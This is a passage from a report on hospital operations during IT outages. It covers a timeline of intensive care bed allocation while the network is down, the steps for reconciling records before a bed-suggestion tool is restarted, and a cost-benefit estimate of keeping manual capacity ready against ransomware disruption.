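| 19:00 | The woman with sepsis will have bed 12 | Senior intensive care doctor, after talking to both patients' doctors |
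| 19:30 | The patient in bed 12 leaves with a paper summary and drug chart | Nurse in charge |
| 20:15 | The woman moves into bed 12 | Nurse in charge, who confirms that a trained nurse is free |
| 20:45 | Another hospital offers a bed for the man, and the doctor declines it | Senior intensive care doctor, after talking to the other hospital |
| 22:00 | The network returns, but bed suggestions stay off | Bed manager |
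| 22:50 | The paper lists and the screen match, and suggestions restart | Bed manager |

The doctor gives the bed to the woman because the man already has a ventilator and an anaesthetist beside him, while the woman's nurse is also looking after four other patients. This leaves the hospital with one fewer anaesthetist for emergency surgery until someone takes over the man's care. Moving the patient in bed 7 would free a second bed, but that patient is no longer well enough to be moved.

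She declines the transfer because an ambulance journey on a ventilator carries its own risks, and she expects another patient to be fit for a ward in the morning. She would accept the transfer if the recovery room could not be staffed overnight.

On another night, nearby hospitals might not offer to take patients. The four San Diego hospitals hit by ransomware in 2021 accounted for about a quarter of the region's acute inpatient discharges, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. In wider US data, McGlave and colleagues found that neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and they found no sign that more of those hospitals' own patients died. A transfer plan should still list hospitals far enough away to escape the same failure.

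### Restarting the tool

When the network returns at 22:00, the screen still shows the unit as it was at 18:00. It lists the former patient in bed 12 as ready for a ward, and the woman as waiting in the emergency department. If the tool restarted at once, it could reserve a ward bed for someone who left at 19:30, then offer bed 12 to the man while the woman was in it. Staff should therefore bring the records up to date first:

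1. Enter the drugs and fluids that patients received during the outage, before anyone gives another dose.
2. Correct the location of every patient who moved, arrived or left.
3. Enter readings and test results with the time they were taken, not the time of typing. Otherwise the tool will treat a blood pressure from 18:30 as current, and the wrong times will distort any later retraining.
4. Have a second person compare the screen with all 20 beds.
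5. Check the tool's first suggestions against the paper list before acting on any of them.

If four hours of readings reach the sepsis alert together, it could flag patients who have since been treated, so a nurse should take new readings before anyone acts on those flags. In this case, the bed manager can restart the bed suggestions without the approvals that follow a suspension, because the tool was not at fault.

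Reconciliation takes much longer after a long outage. Guy's and St Thomas' brought several systems back as read-only at first, to keep their records consistent with systems that were still down. It was still matching paper to electronic records when it published its review in January 2023. Its target was to match all of them, compared with 92% to 95% in normal times. *When all computers shut down*, a study of an Israeli hospital after a ransomware attack, reports that staff managed to enter all the data they had collected by hand into the computer systems.

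### What manual capacity costs

Keeping people ready to work without a tool can cancel the savings that justified buying it. In the screening example, paying radiologists to stand by for 15 hours every week would take up 780 hours a year. If the software fails for four weeks once every five years, the service needs an average of only 12 extra hours a year. An agreement to call radiologists in at a week's notice would therefore make better use of scarce staff than permanent standby.

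Intensive care patients can't wait a week, but preparing to work without the tool is much cheaper here because the nurses and doctors are already there. The extra cost is mostly printing and practice. Suppose the hospital with 1,000 inpatients spends $20,000 a year on both, enough for about 400 hours of staff time. Roughly 4% of US hospitals had a ransomware attack in the six years to 2021, or about 0.7% a year. At 11 extra deaths per attack, the hospital would expect about 0.07 extra deaths a year. If preparation prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would cost about $2.7 million per life saved. US government agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the spending would be worthwhile.

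Nobody has measured what share of these deaths preparation prevents, and if that share is below about 3%, the same spending would fail this test. But the calculation also leaves out the benefit of preparing for outages that aren't ransomware attacks, including the one that hit at least 759 hospitals in a day.

Another option is to spend the money on better technology. A backup in a different region might have spared Guy's and St Thomas' most of its six weeks of working on paper, and the trust spent £1.4 million more than planned on technology in response to the outage. But its existing backup had looked adequate until both sites overheated on the same afternoon, so a hospital with good backups still needs the printed list. A screening service that can't find anyone to do the extra 900 readings a week isn't ready to give up its second readers.
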